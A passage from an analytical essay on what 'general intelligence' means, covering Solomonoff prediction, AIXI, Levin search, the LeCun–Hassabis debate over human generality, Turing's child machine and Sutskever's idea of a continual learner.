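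Majumdar's last major claim is that no program can certify whether a system is AGI. He bases this on Rice's theorem, which generalises the halting problem. Under the theorem, no program can read any other program's text and always tell whether what it computes has a given property, unless all programs have the property or none do. But Majumdar's systems work within a budget. If the list of tasks is finite and every attempt has a time limit, a tester can run all the attempts and count the successes. This makes the question decidable, though the testing may be very expensive.

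### Betting on short programs

If a learner must assume that some patterns are likelier than others, a natural choice is to favor simple ones. Ray Solomonoff made this idea precise in the 1960s. The Kolmogorov complexity of a pattern, K, is the length in bits of the shortest program that produces it. A trillion zeros have a low K because a short loop prints them, while a long string of coin tosses almost always has a K about as large as its own length. Solomonoff's predictor starts by giving each possible source of data a weight of roughly 2^(−K), so each extra bit halves the weight. It then drops every source that the data contradict and predicts what comes next by taking a weighted average of the remaining sources' predictions.

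Solomonoff proved a limit on how much this predictor can ever get wrong. Compare its probabilities with those of an ideal rival that knows the true source, square the difference at each step, and add up the squares forever. As Hutter's *New Error Bounds for Solomonoff Prediction* (2001) explains, the complexity of the true source bounds the expected total. For sequences of 0s and 1s, the bound is

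total squared error ≤ (ln 2)/2 × K

For a source with a K of 1,000 bits, that comes to about 347 over an infinite sequence.

When the sequence involves no chance, the errors are easier to count. The true source starts with a weight of at least 2^(−1000). Whenever the predictor gives the bit that actually comes next a probability of one half or less, at least half of the surviving weight belonged to sources that predicted the wrong bit and are now ruled out. The weight can halve at most 1,000 times before only the true source is left, so the predictor can make at most 1,000 such errors, one for each bit of the program it has to identify. *Monotone Conditional Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* gives a corresponding bound of K ln 2 on the total absolute error, or 693 in this case.

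This guarantee doesn't limit when the errors occur. A source can print zeros for a trillion steps and then switch to something else, and the predictor will be wrong when it does. No predictor can avoid early errors on every sequence, either. Every sequence that starts with some string of 1,000 bits and continues with zeros forever has a complexity of not much more than 1,000. Averaged over all these sequences, every predictor gets half of the first 1,000 bits wrong, for the same reason that every predictor in the table averaged one half.

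A real machine can only approximate Solomonoff's predictor, because finding the shortest program for a pattern would require knowing which programs eventually stop.

### Does the reward earned while learning count?

Prediction is only part of intelligence, since an agent also has to act. Legg and Hutter's *Universal Intelligence* (2007) extends Solomonoff's idea to action and gives their definition of intelligence as a formula:

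Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent and μ is an environment. An environment can be anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and a numerical reward, such as a game of chess. The sum runs over every computable environment whose total reward never exceeds 1. K(μ) is the length of the shortest program that describes the environment, and V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect in it. The score, Υ, is an average that gives simpler environments more weight.

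Deep Blue gets nearly all the reward available at chess, but its overall score is very low because chess is just one environment, and a fairly complex one with a tiny weight. Legg and Hutter show that a very basic learner, which keeps a table of the actions that have brought the most reward after each observation, would score higher.

V adds up rewards from the first step, so the measure counts those an agent receives while it is still learning. Legg and Hutter chose this deliberately. They write that solving a hard problem immediately is "a matter of experience, rather than intelligence". Solving it in the very long run may also take little intelligence, since blind trial and error might be enough. They conclude that intelligence is the ability to learn as quickly as the problem allows.

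They illustrate the trade-off with two agents. One quickly finds a way to earn 0.9 per round. The other averages 0.2 per round for 80 rounds while it explores, then earns 1.0 per round. After 100 rounds the quick agent leads by 90 to 36, but the explorer draws level at round 640 and leads after that. Which agent is better depends on how long the game lasts, much as in the comparison of Systems A and B.

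How much early performance matters depends on the environment, because the formula limits only the total reward, which cannot exceed 1. If an environment offers a reward of 1/2 in the first round, 1/4 in the second and so on, an agent that needs ten rounds to learn the rules has already lost 99.9 per cent of what it could have earned. If the reward comes only after a million rounds, the agent can spend all of them learning. Competence from the start therefore raises an agent's score in environments that reward speed, but an agent can count as intelligent without it.

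Hutter had already defined the agent with the highest possible score, which he called AIXI. It considers every computable environment that could have produced its experience so far, weights them by simplicity, and picks the action with the highest expected future reward. AIXI isn't computable either. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring intelligence by decisions across many environments but rejects weighting them by simplicity.

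### Levin search

A computer could run a universal method for one large class of problems, those where we can check a proposed solution quickly, as with the hash puzzle. Leonid Levin described this method in 1973. It runs all possible programs side by side, gives a program of length l a share 2^(−l) of the computing time, and checks whatever each program produces. *The Fastest and Shortest Algorithm for All Well-Defined Problems* (Hutter, 2002) describes the scheme and notes that the size of the factor 2^l limits its use.

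If a program of l bits can solve the problem in t steps, the search takes about 2^l × t steps. The table shows how long the search takes on a machine that performs 10^18 steps a second, in the most favourable case, t = 1.

| Length of the program | Factor 2^l | Time for the search |
|---|---|---|
| 40 bits | 1.1 × 10^12 | about a microsecond |
| 60 bits | 1.2 × 10^18 | about a second |
| 80 bits | 1.2 × 10^24 | two weeks |
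| 100 bits | 1.3 × 10^30 | 40,000 years |

Most useful programs are far longer than a hundred bits, which is about the length of a twelve-letter word. Theorists nevertheless call Levin search optimal because their notion of optimality disregards constant factors. *A Variation of Levin Search for All Well-Defined Problems* (2017) points out that the slowdown factor depends on the program and not on the size of the particular problem, so it counts as constant. In *How do humans succeed in tasks like proving Fermat's Theorem* (2022), Levin himself objects that this notion ignores such factors completely, and he infers that people must have efficient and fairly universal methods of guessing built in.

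Hutter found a way to avoid the factor. His algorithm searches for a proof that some program solves the problem within a certain time, and uses the best program it has found. According to *The program is still there* (2026), its running time is at most five times the proven bound, plus some time for computing that bound and a constant that doesn't depend on the input. The constant covers the search for the proof, and *An effective Procedure for Speeding up Algorithms* says it is too large for the method to be practical.

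Levin search shows that a machine might eventually solve any problem whose solution can be checked and still be useless in practice, because finding a 100-bit program would take it 40,000 years. If a stored library of earlier routines lets the machine write the same program in 60 bits, the search takes a second. That library must come from the machine's builders or from problems the machine has already solved.

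### Optimal in the end

Perhaps a learner only needs to become perfect eventually. In *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, Lattimore and Hutter (2011) asked whether any agent could start in an unknown computable environment and eventually act as well as an agent that knew the environment all along. They distinguished two versions of this goal. A strongly optimal agent's shortfall in expected future reward must shrink to zero. Weak optimality requires only that the shortfall's average over time shrink to zero, so the agent may keep making serious mistakes forever as long as they become rare enough.

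They proved that no agent can achieve the strong version if it makes its choices without randomness. Suppose an environment has two buttons, where "up" always gives a reward of 1/2 and "down" gives nothing. A strongly optimal agent must at some point stop making long runs of "down", since it would keep losing reward. A second environment behaves identically until that point, but afterwards a long enough run of "down" unlocks a reward of 1 forever. The agent never makes that run, so it keeps collecting 1/2 or less when it could have had at least 3/4, and it can't discover this from its experience.

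No computable agent of this kind can achieve even the weak version. The proof uses the same trick as D. Since the agent is a program, an environment can run a copy of it, predict which button it will press, and reward only the other one. The agent never gets any reward, while a rival that presses the other button gets the maximum every time. Lattimore and Hutter found weakly optimal agents, but no computer could run them, and they work only for some ways of valuing the future against the present.

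An agent can achieve the strong version by exploring at random. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) describes an agent that is more likely to explore the more it expects to learn. If it looks only a bounded distance ahead, its performance approaches the best possible in every computable environment, including those that involve chance. In the example with the buttons, such an agent keeps a small and shrinking probability of pressing "down" long enough to reach the prize, so it eventually finds it.

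None of these guarantees has a deadline. An agent could blunder for a billion years and still be optimal in the limit.

### Traps and bad assumptions

An agent can also be optimal in the limit and still earn nothing. Suppose it faces two identical doors that lock behind it. One leads to a room where it earns 1 forever, the other to a room where it earns nothing. If the agent picks the left door with probability p, it succeeds with probability p when the prize is on the left and 1 − p when it is on the right, so it can't guarantee better than an even chance of success. Once it is in the wrong room, it can't learn anything useful. As Lattimore and Hutter concede, the agent then counts as optimal, because no agent could do better from there.

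Legg and Hutter give a grimmer example. A man lays out twenty $10 notes and asks "Yes or no?" about each. "Yes" wins the note the first twelve times, so any intelligent player says yes to the thirteenth, and the man shoots the player. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might have said no and lived. Legg and Hutter argue that intelligence means choosing what the evidence favours, which doesn't guarantee success.

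Much of the theory of reinforcement learning, in which agents learn from rewards, avoids such cases by assuming that an agent can always get back from any state to any other. *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent* (2020), by the same three authors as the random explorer, drops that assumption. It shows that an agent certain to become optimal in every computable environment has to keep trying everything. If the agent can never settle into near-perfect rewards, it will with probability 1 either destroy itself or lose the ability to do so, which in the real world would mean losing most of its other abilities. The paper also proposes a more modest agent that leaves exploration to a mentor. In the long run, this agent does at least as well as the mentor and asks for help less and less.

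AIXI, by contrast, may explore too little. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, traced this to its prior, the weights it starts with. These weights depend on the programming language used to measure program length. The choice of language hardly matters for prediction, where changing it adds at most a fixed number of errors, but it can be decisive for an agent that acts.

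Leike and Hutter construct a language in which one of the simplest hypotheses is that any departure from a certain routine leads to zero reward forever. With one choice of numbers, a supposedly ideal agent gives this hypothesis a probability of about 91 per cent. It therefore expects a reward of less than 0.1 from trying anything else, and it keeps to the routine as long as it expects more than that from doing so. Following the routine never tests the hypothesis, so the probability never falls. If the routine is to predict every third bit correctly and get the others wrong, the agent earns 1/3 per bit, less than the 1/2 it would earn on average by guessing at random.

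The language also affects the measure of intelligence. Leike and Hutter prove that with a suitable language, AIXI can score close to the minimum on a measure based on another language, and an agent that does nothing can score close to the maximum. They reasonably call the languages in their proofs unnatural, but nobody has found an agreed definition of a natural one, so they conclude that AIXI is only a relative standard of intelligence. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) notes that extra exploration reduces the problem, although exploration can be dangerous in a world with traps.

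### Can an ideal learner be competent at the start?

In general, an agent can't solve every problem from the start. Lattimore and Hutter observe that an agent in an unknown environment has to spend some time exploring, so it can't follow the best strategy immediately. More computing power doesn't help, because the limit applies even to AIXI, a theoretical agent with unlimited computing power. The agent lacks information about which environment it is in, and it can get that only from experience or from whoever built it.

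Builders can give a system much of its knowledge before release. *Algorithmic Complexity Bounds on Future Prediction Errors* shows that after a predictor has seen some data, its remaining errors depend on how much of the source's complexity those data leave unexplained, plus a correction term. If a source has a complexity of 1,000 bits and the training data reveal 900 of them, the predictor will make at most about 100 more errors instead of 1,000, apart from the correction. A system trained this way can look competent from the moment it goes on sale because it did most of its learning earlier. This advantage covers only environments that resemble the training data. In an environment that has nothing in common with them, the system could again make up to 1,000 errors.

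## Whether human intelligence counts as general

Humans are the only agreed example of general intelligence. If they are really specialists who think they are generalists, then nobody has ever seen a general intelligence, and a system "as general as a human" would also be a specialist.

In December 2025 Yann LeCun, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on neural networks, said on a podcast that the concept of general intelligence makes no sense and that human generality is an illusion. Demis Hassabis, the chief executive of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect". The Decoder reported the exchange in *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*. Two months after the exchange, Goldfeder and colleagues, including LeCun, published a fuller case against human generality.

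According to Fortune (2026), both men said at Davos in January that large language models are not a path to human-level intelligence, so their dispute was not about chatbots. Hassabis is the more optimistic of the two. The Decoder reports that he told Google's 2026 developer conference that AGI is possible within five years.

### The case against human generality

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that natural selection fitted people for survival in the physical world, so we find easy what our ancestors needed to do, which is not always simple. Their evidence is Moravec's paradox, the observation that tasks people find easy tend to be hard for computers, and the reverse. Computers could do calculus decades ago, but robots have had far more trouble with laundry and doorknobs. In *Learning Abstractions* (LeCun and Manyika, 2026), a published conversation, LeCun adds that people once made careers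 out of filling in tables of logarithms, which a computer does much better.

The paradox shows that people are poor judges of how hard a task is, not that their range of abilities is narrow. Nobody needed calculus on the savannah, yet many teenagers learn it. If people could learn only the tasks evolution selected for, teenagers couldn't learn calculus at all, even slowly and with effort.

Chess is LeCun's favourite example of the limits of human intelligence. He tells Manyika that if we had general intelligence, you couldn't buy a $30 gadget that beats you at chess. Goldfeder and colleagues argue that even Magnus Carlsen, often called the greatest player of all time, is good at the game only by human standards. LeCun attributes this weakness to people lacking the speed and memory to search through possible moves. A typical position offers about 35 legal moves, so looking three moves ahead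 for each side means considering about 35^6, or 1.8 billion, sequences. Checking them all would take a person 58 years at one a second, and a program 18 seconds at 100 million a second.

That is a large difference in skill under a tight time limit, but it is little evidence of how many things each can do. The $30 gadget can only play chess, while people can learn chess, teach it and build the gadget. Carlsen's defeats show that humans can't reach the highest possible level at everything they learn, but hardly anyone claims they can.

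The argument from blind spots is harder to assess. Goldfeder and colleagues hold that people feel general because they can't perceive what they are unable to do. A possible example is a set of a thousand photographs of cats and dogs whose pixels have all been shuffled in the same way. A person sees only visual noise, but a learning program that ignores the positions of pixels can tell the cats from the dogs exactly as well as before, using a pattern that people can't see.

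But a person who suspected a shuffle could measure which pixels tend to have similar brightness, infer which ones used to be neighbours, and reassemble the pictures. Goldfeder and colleagues themselves mention echolocation, which some animals do far better than people, and we know this because biologists discovered it. People can evidently find some of their blind spots. There may be others that nobody has thought to look for, and the argument gives no way to estimate how many.

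### General or universal?

Hassabis answered that LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence. He conceded that any practical, finite system must specialise to some degree in the kind of data it learns from, as the no-free-lunch theorem implies in practice. But he wrote that a general system's architecture can, in theory, learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, and that human brains are approximate Turing machines.

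This does answer the argument from chess, because people lack only the time and memory to play as well as the programs. Turing modelled his machine on a clerk working with pencil and paper, and a patient enough clerk could run a chess program by hand and beat Carlsen. If the program took a hundred billion steps to choose a move and the clerk managed one step a second, each move would take about 3,000 years.

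However, the clerk only follows instructions, as any computer does, and if that were enough, every laptop would be a general intelligence. Hassabis needs the stronger claim that the system can *learn* anything computable, which is false if taken literally. For any computable learner, a program can run a copy of it and print the opposite of each bit it predicts, just as an environment can reward only the button an agent doesn't press. The learner is then always wrong, however much time, memory and data it has. The same is true of a brain if it is a Turing machine.

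People can at least learn to carry out any computable procedure that somebody explains to them, if they have enough paper and patience, and they can discover many procedures for themselves. Hassabis's better evidence concerns discovery. He finds it amazing that people invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

Goldfeder and colleagues deny that they have confused anything. They distinguish universal intelligence, the ability to act intelligently in all computable environments, from what Hassabis seems to mean by general intelligence, the ability to adapt to any computable task given time and resources. They say humans can do neither. They doubt that brains are even approximately equivalent to Turing machines, and they add that people, with finite memory, time and attention, handle only "a tiny sliver of possible problems".

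A human brain can represent only a tiny fraction of all possible functions. For example, there are 2^64, or about 1.8 × 10^19, black-and-white pictures of eight by eight pixels. A yes-or-no question about these pictures corresponds to a function that assigns a yes or no to each one, so there are 2^(1.8 × 10^19) such functions. A brain that stored 10^16 bits, a generous estimate, could be in at most 2^(10^16) states, so it could represent fewer than one in 2^(10^19) of these functions.

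But nearly all these functions are noise, like most of the labellings in the no-free-lunch theorem. LeCun himself tells Manyika that almost everything is random by any measure of complexity. If so, there is almost nothing to learn outside the tiny fraction of functions that people can represent. The same limit applies to any physical machine. If the pictures are 17 by 17 pixels, a list of answers has about 10^87 entries, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so no machine could represent more than a tiny fraction of those functions either.

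### Fact and vocabulary

Despite the insults, the two sides agree on a lot. Both accept that computers beat people at chess, that brains are finite and that finite systems have to specialise. LeCun tells Manyika there is "no question" in his mind that machines will one day match humans in all domains, and that he objects only to the word "general". Goldfeder and colleagues also grant that people can do or quickly learn "a wide range of incredible things", which is very close to what most people mean by general intelligence.

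They are right that it is circular to define "general" as "able to do what humans do" and then present humans as evidence that generality exists. Hassabis's argument isn't circular, because he defines generality by what is computable. His mistake is to choose a standard that humans fail, when he could have defended human generality with a lower one.

The two sides disagree, among other things, about how sharply people's ability to learn declines as tasks become less like those our ancestors faced. Goldfeder and colleagues claim that people can't reach a high level at many such tasks, while Hassabis thinks modern civilisation shows how far people can go. An experiment could address this by teaching people unfamiliar tasks that vary in how closely they resemble ancestral life, and comparing how fast people and a learning program improve. Neither side cites such an experiment, and each instead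 offers a single example that favours its view, chess in one case and aircraft in the other.

### One machine or many specialists

The other factual disagreement is about what to build. Goldfeder and colleagues want the field to replace AGI with superhuman adaptable intelligence, which they would measure by how fast a system learns new tasks. They expect specialized systems to do best, and their slogan is that the AI that folds our proteins shouldn't be the AI that folds our laundry. They cite AlphaFold, which owed its success to task-specific training and design, and negative transfer, where training a system on one task makes it worse at another.

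One general argument is that finite energy spread over infinitely many tasks leaves almost none for each. This assumes that the tasks have nothing in common. Suppose that mastering a task takes 100 units of training, 90 of which go on material that every task shares. Training separate specialists for 100 tasks takes 10,000 units. One system that learns the shared material once and then all 100 tasks needs 90 + 1,000 = 1,090 units, which would be enough to train only ten specialists. If the tasks share nothing, the saving disappears, and negative transfer would make the single system need more training than the specialists. Whether a single system needs less training depends on how much real tasks have in common, and we can't learn that from the no-free-lunch theorem.

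Goldfeder and colleagues also allow an exception. They say a system that folds both proteins and laundry won't match the protein specialist unless it develops specialised parts, for example by routing each problem to a different component. Just as a company with separate accounts and sales departments is still one company, a machine with specialised parts could still be one general machine.

It also matters who makes the specialists. A reader commenting on *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence*, a 2014 online essay, suggests that the nearest thing to a general intelligence module may be a "skill acquisition module", which wouldn't be generally intelligent by itself but could produce specialised modules for particular domains. A superhuman adaptable intelligence would seem to need something like this to learn new tasks quickly. If it has one, it is a general intelligence under another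 name. If human engineers have to design each specialist and connect it to the others, the adaptability belongs largely to the engineers.

### Doing a task and building something that does it

In a 2022 podcast interview, Blake Richards ruled out a machine that is "literally good at anything". He also expected separate AI systems for science, robotics and conversation, and no single system that could predict how proteins fold, manage traffic, manufacture new materials and chat about your grandmother's latest visit. He based this partly on Gato, a DeepMind model trained on many kinds of task. On his reading of the results, Gato still gained more from training within a domain than from training across all of them. Gato was one early model, so its results are weak evidence about what later models can do.

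Steven Byrnes, who works on AI safety, replied in *Response to Blake Richards* by inserting a few words into the prediction. He asks whether one system could *build a system* for predicting how proteins fold, *build a system* for managing traffic, and so on. He grants that expertise in protein folding and in directing traffic don't overlap, but argues that working out what kind of system would do each job, and getting it built, takes similar skills. He suggests asking the founder of any successful startup to list everything they have had to figure out.

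Byrnes's main example is John von Neumann. Besides the protein problem, he imagines giving von Neumann a robotics laboratory, money for technicians and thirty years to produce a robot traffic guard, or enough money to buy land and hire staff for a factory that makes new materials. In each case, Byrnes says he doesn't know whether von Neumann would succeed, but thinks he might. That is enough to show that the lack of overlap between the jobs doesn't make a single general system impossible, but not that one exists or would be efficient. *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* raises the possibility that any generalist would perform very poorly compared with a specialist, but counters that you could make a good generalist by connecting specialists.

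Richards was discussing a system that does four jobs, but Byrnes's rewording also lets the system spend decades and a fortune preparing for each one. A traffic controller has to decide within seconds, so a system that needs thirty years to build one can't manage traffic until it has finished. Richards could therefore be right about every system on its first day, even if Byrnes is right about some of them later.

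### Does help from tools and other AIs count?

Byrnes counts all kinds of help as part of the system's own ability. His imagined AGI can copy itself and give each copy a different job. If it can't write good advertising, it can train another AI that does. Richards had said that human society is good at many things because it calls on different specialists, and wondered how far anyone would call such an arrangement an AGI. Byrnes answers that he "absolutely 100%" would.

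A thousand copies of von Neumann know what one von Neumann knows, and if the work divides neatly, they can finish in a day what would take him a thousand days. The copies add working time, so the system can solve more problems by a deadline, but they don't give it a new kind of ability.

Tool use makes an agent's generality harder to judge. An agent that downloads AlphaFold can predict a protein's shape, but so can a student who knows almost nothing about proteins. Using the download this way shows that the agent can find and operate a tool. Inventing AlphaFold when nobody else has would show much more. To tell these abilities apart, a tester could take the tool away and see whether the agent finds another way to do the job, or set a task for which no tool exists.

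If delegation always counted, generality would be easy to achieve. A receptionist with a good address book could forward every request to a suitable expert and pass back the answers, but we wouldn't say the receptionist can fold proteins. A system deserves more credit if it works out what help it needs, describes the job properly and notices when the answer is wrong. Byrnes's AGI does even more, because it trains the advertising specialist itself.

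Banning tools altogether would be unfair, because people can't do much science without them either. Testers should instead state which tools are available and give every candidate the same ones. Suppose a short script that sends each task to the tool most likely to solve it solves 70 tasks out of 100, and an AI system with the same tools solves 90. At least 20 of the system's successes can't be explained by the tools and a simple way of choosing between them.

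### What chimpanzees can't learn

Comparing humans with chimpanzees avoids some of the circularity that Goldfeder and colleagues complain about, because the comparison is about which species can learn more kinds of thing. Humans share about 95 per cent of their DNA with chimpanzees and have brains only about three times as large. Yet humans, as Byrnes describes them, have spread to every continent, built computers and walked on the moon.

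Evolution can't have supplied a separate instinct for each of these achievements. People have been writing for only around 5,000 years, or some 200 generations, which is far too short to evolve an instinct for algebra. Humans more likely have some set of abilities that help with many tasks. Even tasks as different as sailing a ship and forging a sword involve planning in stages and correcting one's movements along the way. If better planning and better control help with both, that would help explain why one species is better than its relatives at sailing, forging and thousands of other things.

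The objection that language and culture made the difference is surely partly right, because they let people pool and pass on discoveries that no individual could have made. A person who grew up alone would not invent calculus. But several researchers have raised chimpanzees among humans and tried to teach them language. Some of the animals learned more than a hundred signs, but none went on to read books or study algebra. Since access to human culture was not enough for them, individual human brains must be unusually good at absorbing it.

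The comparison doesn't identify which abilities are responsible or show that there is only one. It also involves just two species and doesn't show how much further a mind could go. Still, it is direct evidence of breadth, which is what "general" ordinarily means.

Psychologists also speak of general intelligence because of the *g* factor. According to Scientific American, people who do well on one set of cognitive questions tend to do well on others, and many researchers attribute this to some shared, measurable aspect of the mind. Gary Lupyan and others dispute that interpretation. Their dispute hardly affects whether human intelligence counts as general, because *g* concerns differences between people and wouldn't explain how the intelligence they share works.

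### The continuum fallacy

Some defenders of general intelligence accuse its critics of a continuum fallacy, the mistake of denying a difference because it is a matter of degree. The critics point out that a small program that stores the answer to a hash puzzle can solve a problem that no superintelligence could. They infer that no intelligence is perfectly general and that systems only solve more or fewer problems, and they conclude that humans are not especially general. This conclusion doesn't follow, just as the absence of infinitely tall people doesn't show that nobody is tall.

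LeCun comes close to this when he speaks to Manyika. He says that no system can solve every problem in the world and therefore any system has to be specialised, and he describes human intelligence as "not general at all". The no-free-lunch theorem supports the denial that any learner does well at everything. It can't support "not at all", since a system can fall short of perfect generality and still be far more general than a chimpanzee or a chess computer. (Strictly, this is a false choice between all and nothing, but the objection is sound whatever we call it.)

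The charge doesn't refute LeCun's whole case. His claim that evolution left humans with a narrow range of things they can learn well is about where humans stand on the continuum, and only evidence about human learning can refute it.

A continuum also doesn't imply that we can rank everything on it. Chilson and Schwitzgebel reject what they call the linear model of intelligence, on which all intelligent beings can be roughly ordered from less to more intelligent. Chimpanzees climb trees better than we do, so humans aren't better at everything. But suppose chimpanzees did better in 10 of 1,000 domains. They would rank higher overall only if those 10 together counted for more than the other 990. Few comparisons are this lopsided. A comparison between a human and a present-day AI system may depend much more on how we weight the domains.

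### Abilities that trade off against each other

Alison Gopnik's example of young children, who learn flexibly but plan badly, suggests that abilities can also limit each other. If the features that make a mind good at learning also make it bad at planning, no mind can excel at both at once. Gopnik says that similar limitations apply to machines. Goldfeder and colleagues similarly say that a generalist species carries traits for several environments but never the ideal combination for any one of them.

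The *g* factor doesn't rule out Gopnik's trade-offs. Psychologists find that people who are good at one thing tend to be good at others, while trade-offs alone would make them worse. But good health or schooling could raise all of a person's abilities and hide a conflict between them. Similarly, money spent on a house can't also go on a car, yet people with expensive houses tend to have expensive cars because some people have more money.

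Such trade-offs limit how good a mind can get at each ability more than they limit the range of things it can do. A mind that is fairly good at both learning and planning can handle problems of both kinds, even if specialists do better at each. People also spread the conflict over time, exploring as children and planning as adults. A machine might avoid some of it by running two copies of itself with different settings, one to explore and one to plan, although it would still need a way to choose which copy to rely on.

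## How a general learner gains abilities it lacks at the start

A machine could also begin with few abilities and acquire the rest. Turing (1950) arrived at this idea by estimating how long it would take to write a program that could pass for a person in typed conversation. He guessed that the program would need no more than about a billion binary digits, and he could write about a thousand a day. At that rate, sixty programmers might finish in fifty years if they discarded nothing, so he looked for a faster method.

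Turing reasoned that an adult mind comes from its state at birth, its education and its other experience. Programmers could therefore write a program that simulates a child's mind and teach it the rest. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank pages, so that the program would be fairly easy to write. He didn't expect the first attempt to succeed. An experimenter would teach one child machine, see how well it learned, then change the design and try again. This resembles evolution, but Turing hoped it would be faster, because an experimenter who finds the cause of a weakness can probably think of a change that would fix it.

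Even a machine designed to learn like a child needs some abilities at the start. The one Turing described learns from rewards and punishments, so it needs a rule for changing its behaviour in response to them. But if the teacher has no other way to communicate, each reward or punishment can convey at most one yes-or-no answer. A text of 1,000 characters, using 26 letters and a space, could take up to about 4,800 such answers to convey. Turing imagined a child having to discover a poem this way, with a blow for every "no". The machine therefore also needs a language in which the teacher can give it instructions. Turing left open how much more to build in, and considered both a very simple design and one with a complete system of logic.

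Turing argued that a machine governed by fixed rules can still learn, because learning changes only less fundamental rules. He compared this to the Constitution of the United States, under which ordinary laws can change. He had taught one child machine a few things himself, but he admitted that his teaching method was too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success.

### Direct and indirect reach

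Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* distinguishes what a system can do now from what it could do by first building something better. *Superintelligence 5*, a reading group's summary of one chapter, calls these its direct and indirect reach. Bostrom compares three kinds of superintelligence: one that thinks like a person but much faster, one made of many smaller minds working together, and one that can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice. Their direct reach differs because they are good at different tasks, but they have the same indirect reach because each could eventually lead to the others.

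The distinction applies to weaker systems too. *Superintelligence 8*, from the same reading group, gives the example of an AI that is very good at AI research and uses that skill to build its own social skills. Byrnes relied on a similar idea when he asked whether one system could build a traffic controller instead of being one.

A system's indirect reach depends on its budget and on how reliably it works. Suppose it needs five stages to build a tool it lacks, and each has an 80 per cent chance of success. The chance that all five succeed is 33 per cent. If the system can recognise a failed stage and retry it once, each stage's chance of success rises to 96 per cent, and the chance that all five succeed rises to 82 per cent. Two systems with the same skills can therefore differ greatly in indirect reach if only one can tell when a stage has failed.

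### Sutskever's learner

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and of the company Safe Superintelligence, wants to build a machine that learns its jobs after release. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel interviewed him in *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research* in November 2025. Like Mitchell, Sutskever traces the term AGI to dissatisfaction with narrow AI, and he adds that pre-training strengthened its hold. Pre-training is the stage in which a language model learns from a huge body of text and improves at almost everything at once. In his view the two ideas overshot the target. He said that "a human being is not an AGI", because people have a foundation of skills but lack a huge amount of knowledge, and rely on continual learning to get it. (On the usual definition people do have general intelligence, so this part of his argument is about the word.)

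Sutskever imagines releasing the equivalent of a "superintelligent 15-year-old", a great student who knows very little and goes on to become a programmer or a doctor. Patel described this as "a mind which can learn to do every single job", rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever agreed. Patel attributed the idea of a mind that already knows every job to OpenAI's Charter, but the Charter requires only "most economically valuable work".

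Sutskever thinks today's models generalise much worse than people, and he illustrates this with two students. One practises competitive programming for 10,000 hours and becomes one of the best. The other practises for 100 hours and also does very well. Patel and Sutskever both expect the second student to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models resemble the first. Developers train models on every competition problem they can find, so high scores don't show that the models would do well at other work.

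A teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but Sutskever concedes that evolution may have supplied much of the necessary eyesight and coordination. Mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have done the same, so he infers that people have a better way of learning. That is plausible, though people may also reuse older abilities, such as language, when they learn mathematics. Sutskever said he has ideas about how to build such a learner but can't discuss them freely, so nobody outside his company can assess them.

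### Learning an unfamiliar job

Suppose an importer asks an AI system to fill in customs declarations, which it has never done before. Every product needs a code from an official list of about 5,000 entries, and the code determines the duty.

The system first has to notice that it doesn't know how to do the job. For example, two codes may seem to fit a gift box containing a mug and a packet of tea. If the system can estimate its own confidence, it can stop and look for help. Otherwise, it enters the code for tea, and nothing prompts it to learn. Sutskever credits learner drivers with this ability, since they immediately sense how badly they are driving.

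It then looks for the rules, which requires the ability to read, a search tool, permission to use it and some judgement about which sources to trust. Under the rules, roughly, a set takes the code of the item that gives it its essential character. A system that couldn't read them would have to guess codes until the customs office accepted one, much like Turing's child with the poem. Each rejection would rule out only one code in 5,000, so it would need about 2,500 guesses on average for a single product.

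A system can know a rule without being able to apply it. It can practise on the importer's old declarations by covering up the codes and trying to work them out. This requires the ability to turn a written rule into a procedure, and a place to make mistakes without doing much harm. Without old declarations, the system would have to practise on real shipments, and the importer would pay the fines. Some tasks offer no safe way to practise, such as choosing between two doors that lock behind the agent.

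Practice helps only if the system finds out which attempts were good. With old declarations, it can compare its codes with the correct ones. With a new product, it may not learn the correct code until an audit months later. Sutskever describes a similar problem in reinforcement learning. In the simplest method, a model takes perhaps thousands of steps, receives one score at the end, and learns nothing before then. A value function, which estimates how well things are going, provides feedback sooner. For example, a chess player who loses a piece knows that something went wrong before the game ends.

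Sutskever suspects that emotions are part of people's value function. He recalls reading about a man who stopped feeling emotion after brain damage and took hours to choose his socks, though he could still speak well and solve puzzles. This is a single case, told from memory. Sutskever also says that a system without a value function can do anything it could do with one, only more slowly, so a learner with enough time could start without one.

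The system must next store the lesson in a useful form. The code for this gift box helps only when the same box comes in again, while a rule for sets helps with thousands of products. The system therefore needs a memory it can write to and a way to decide what is worth storing. Without one, it has to work out the rule again for every shipment, and if it stores the wrong rule, it will repeat the mistake until somebody corrects it.

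Finally, it has to remember the rule when it is given a shaving kit, which looks nothing like a mug and tea. Having a record of the lesson isn't enough. Sutskever describes asking a model to fix a bug in a program. The model fixes it but introduces a second bug, and when the user points this out, it fixes the second by bringing back the first. The conversation contains both failures, so the model has the information it needs but doesn't use it.

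The system started with no knowledge of customs, but it had to be able to read, judge its own work and remember. Even after learning, it will sometimes choose the wrong code. Turing remarked that learned processes never produce completely certain results, because a machine couldn't unlearn them if they did.

### Where the lesson is kept

A system can keep what it learns in the text of the current session, in saved notes and tools, or in the model itself. A language model can learn within a session because its output depends on the earlier text. In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment*, an essay on AI safety, Thane Ruthenis (2023) gives an example. If a user tells a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and asks for 3 + vulpnftj, the model answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that word used as a variable. It has learned what the word means, but it loses that knowledge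 when the session ends unless something saves it.

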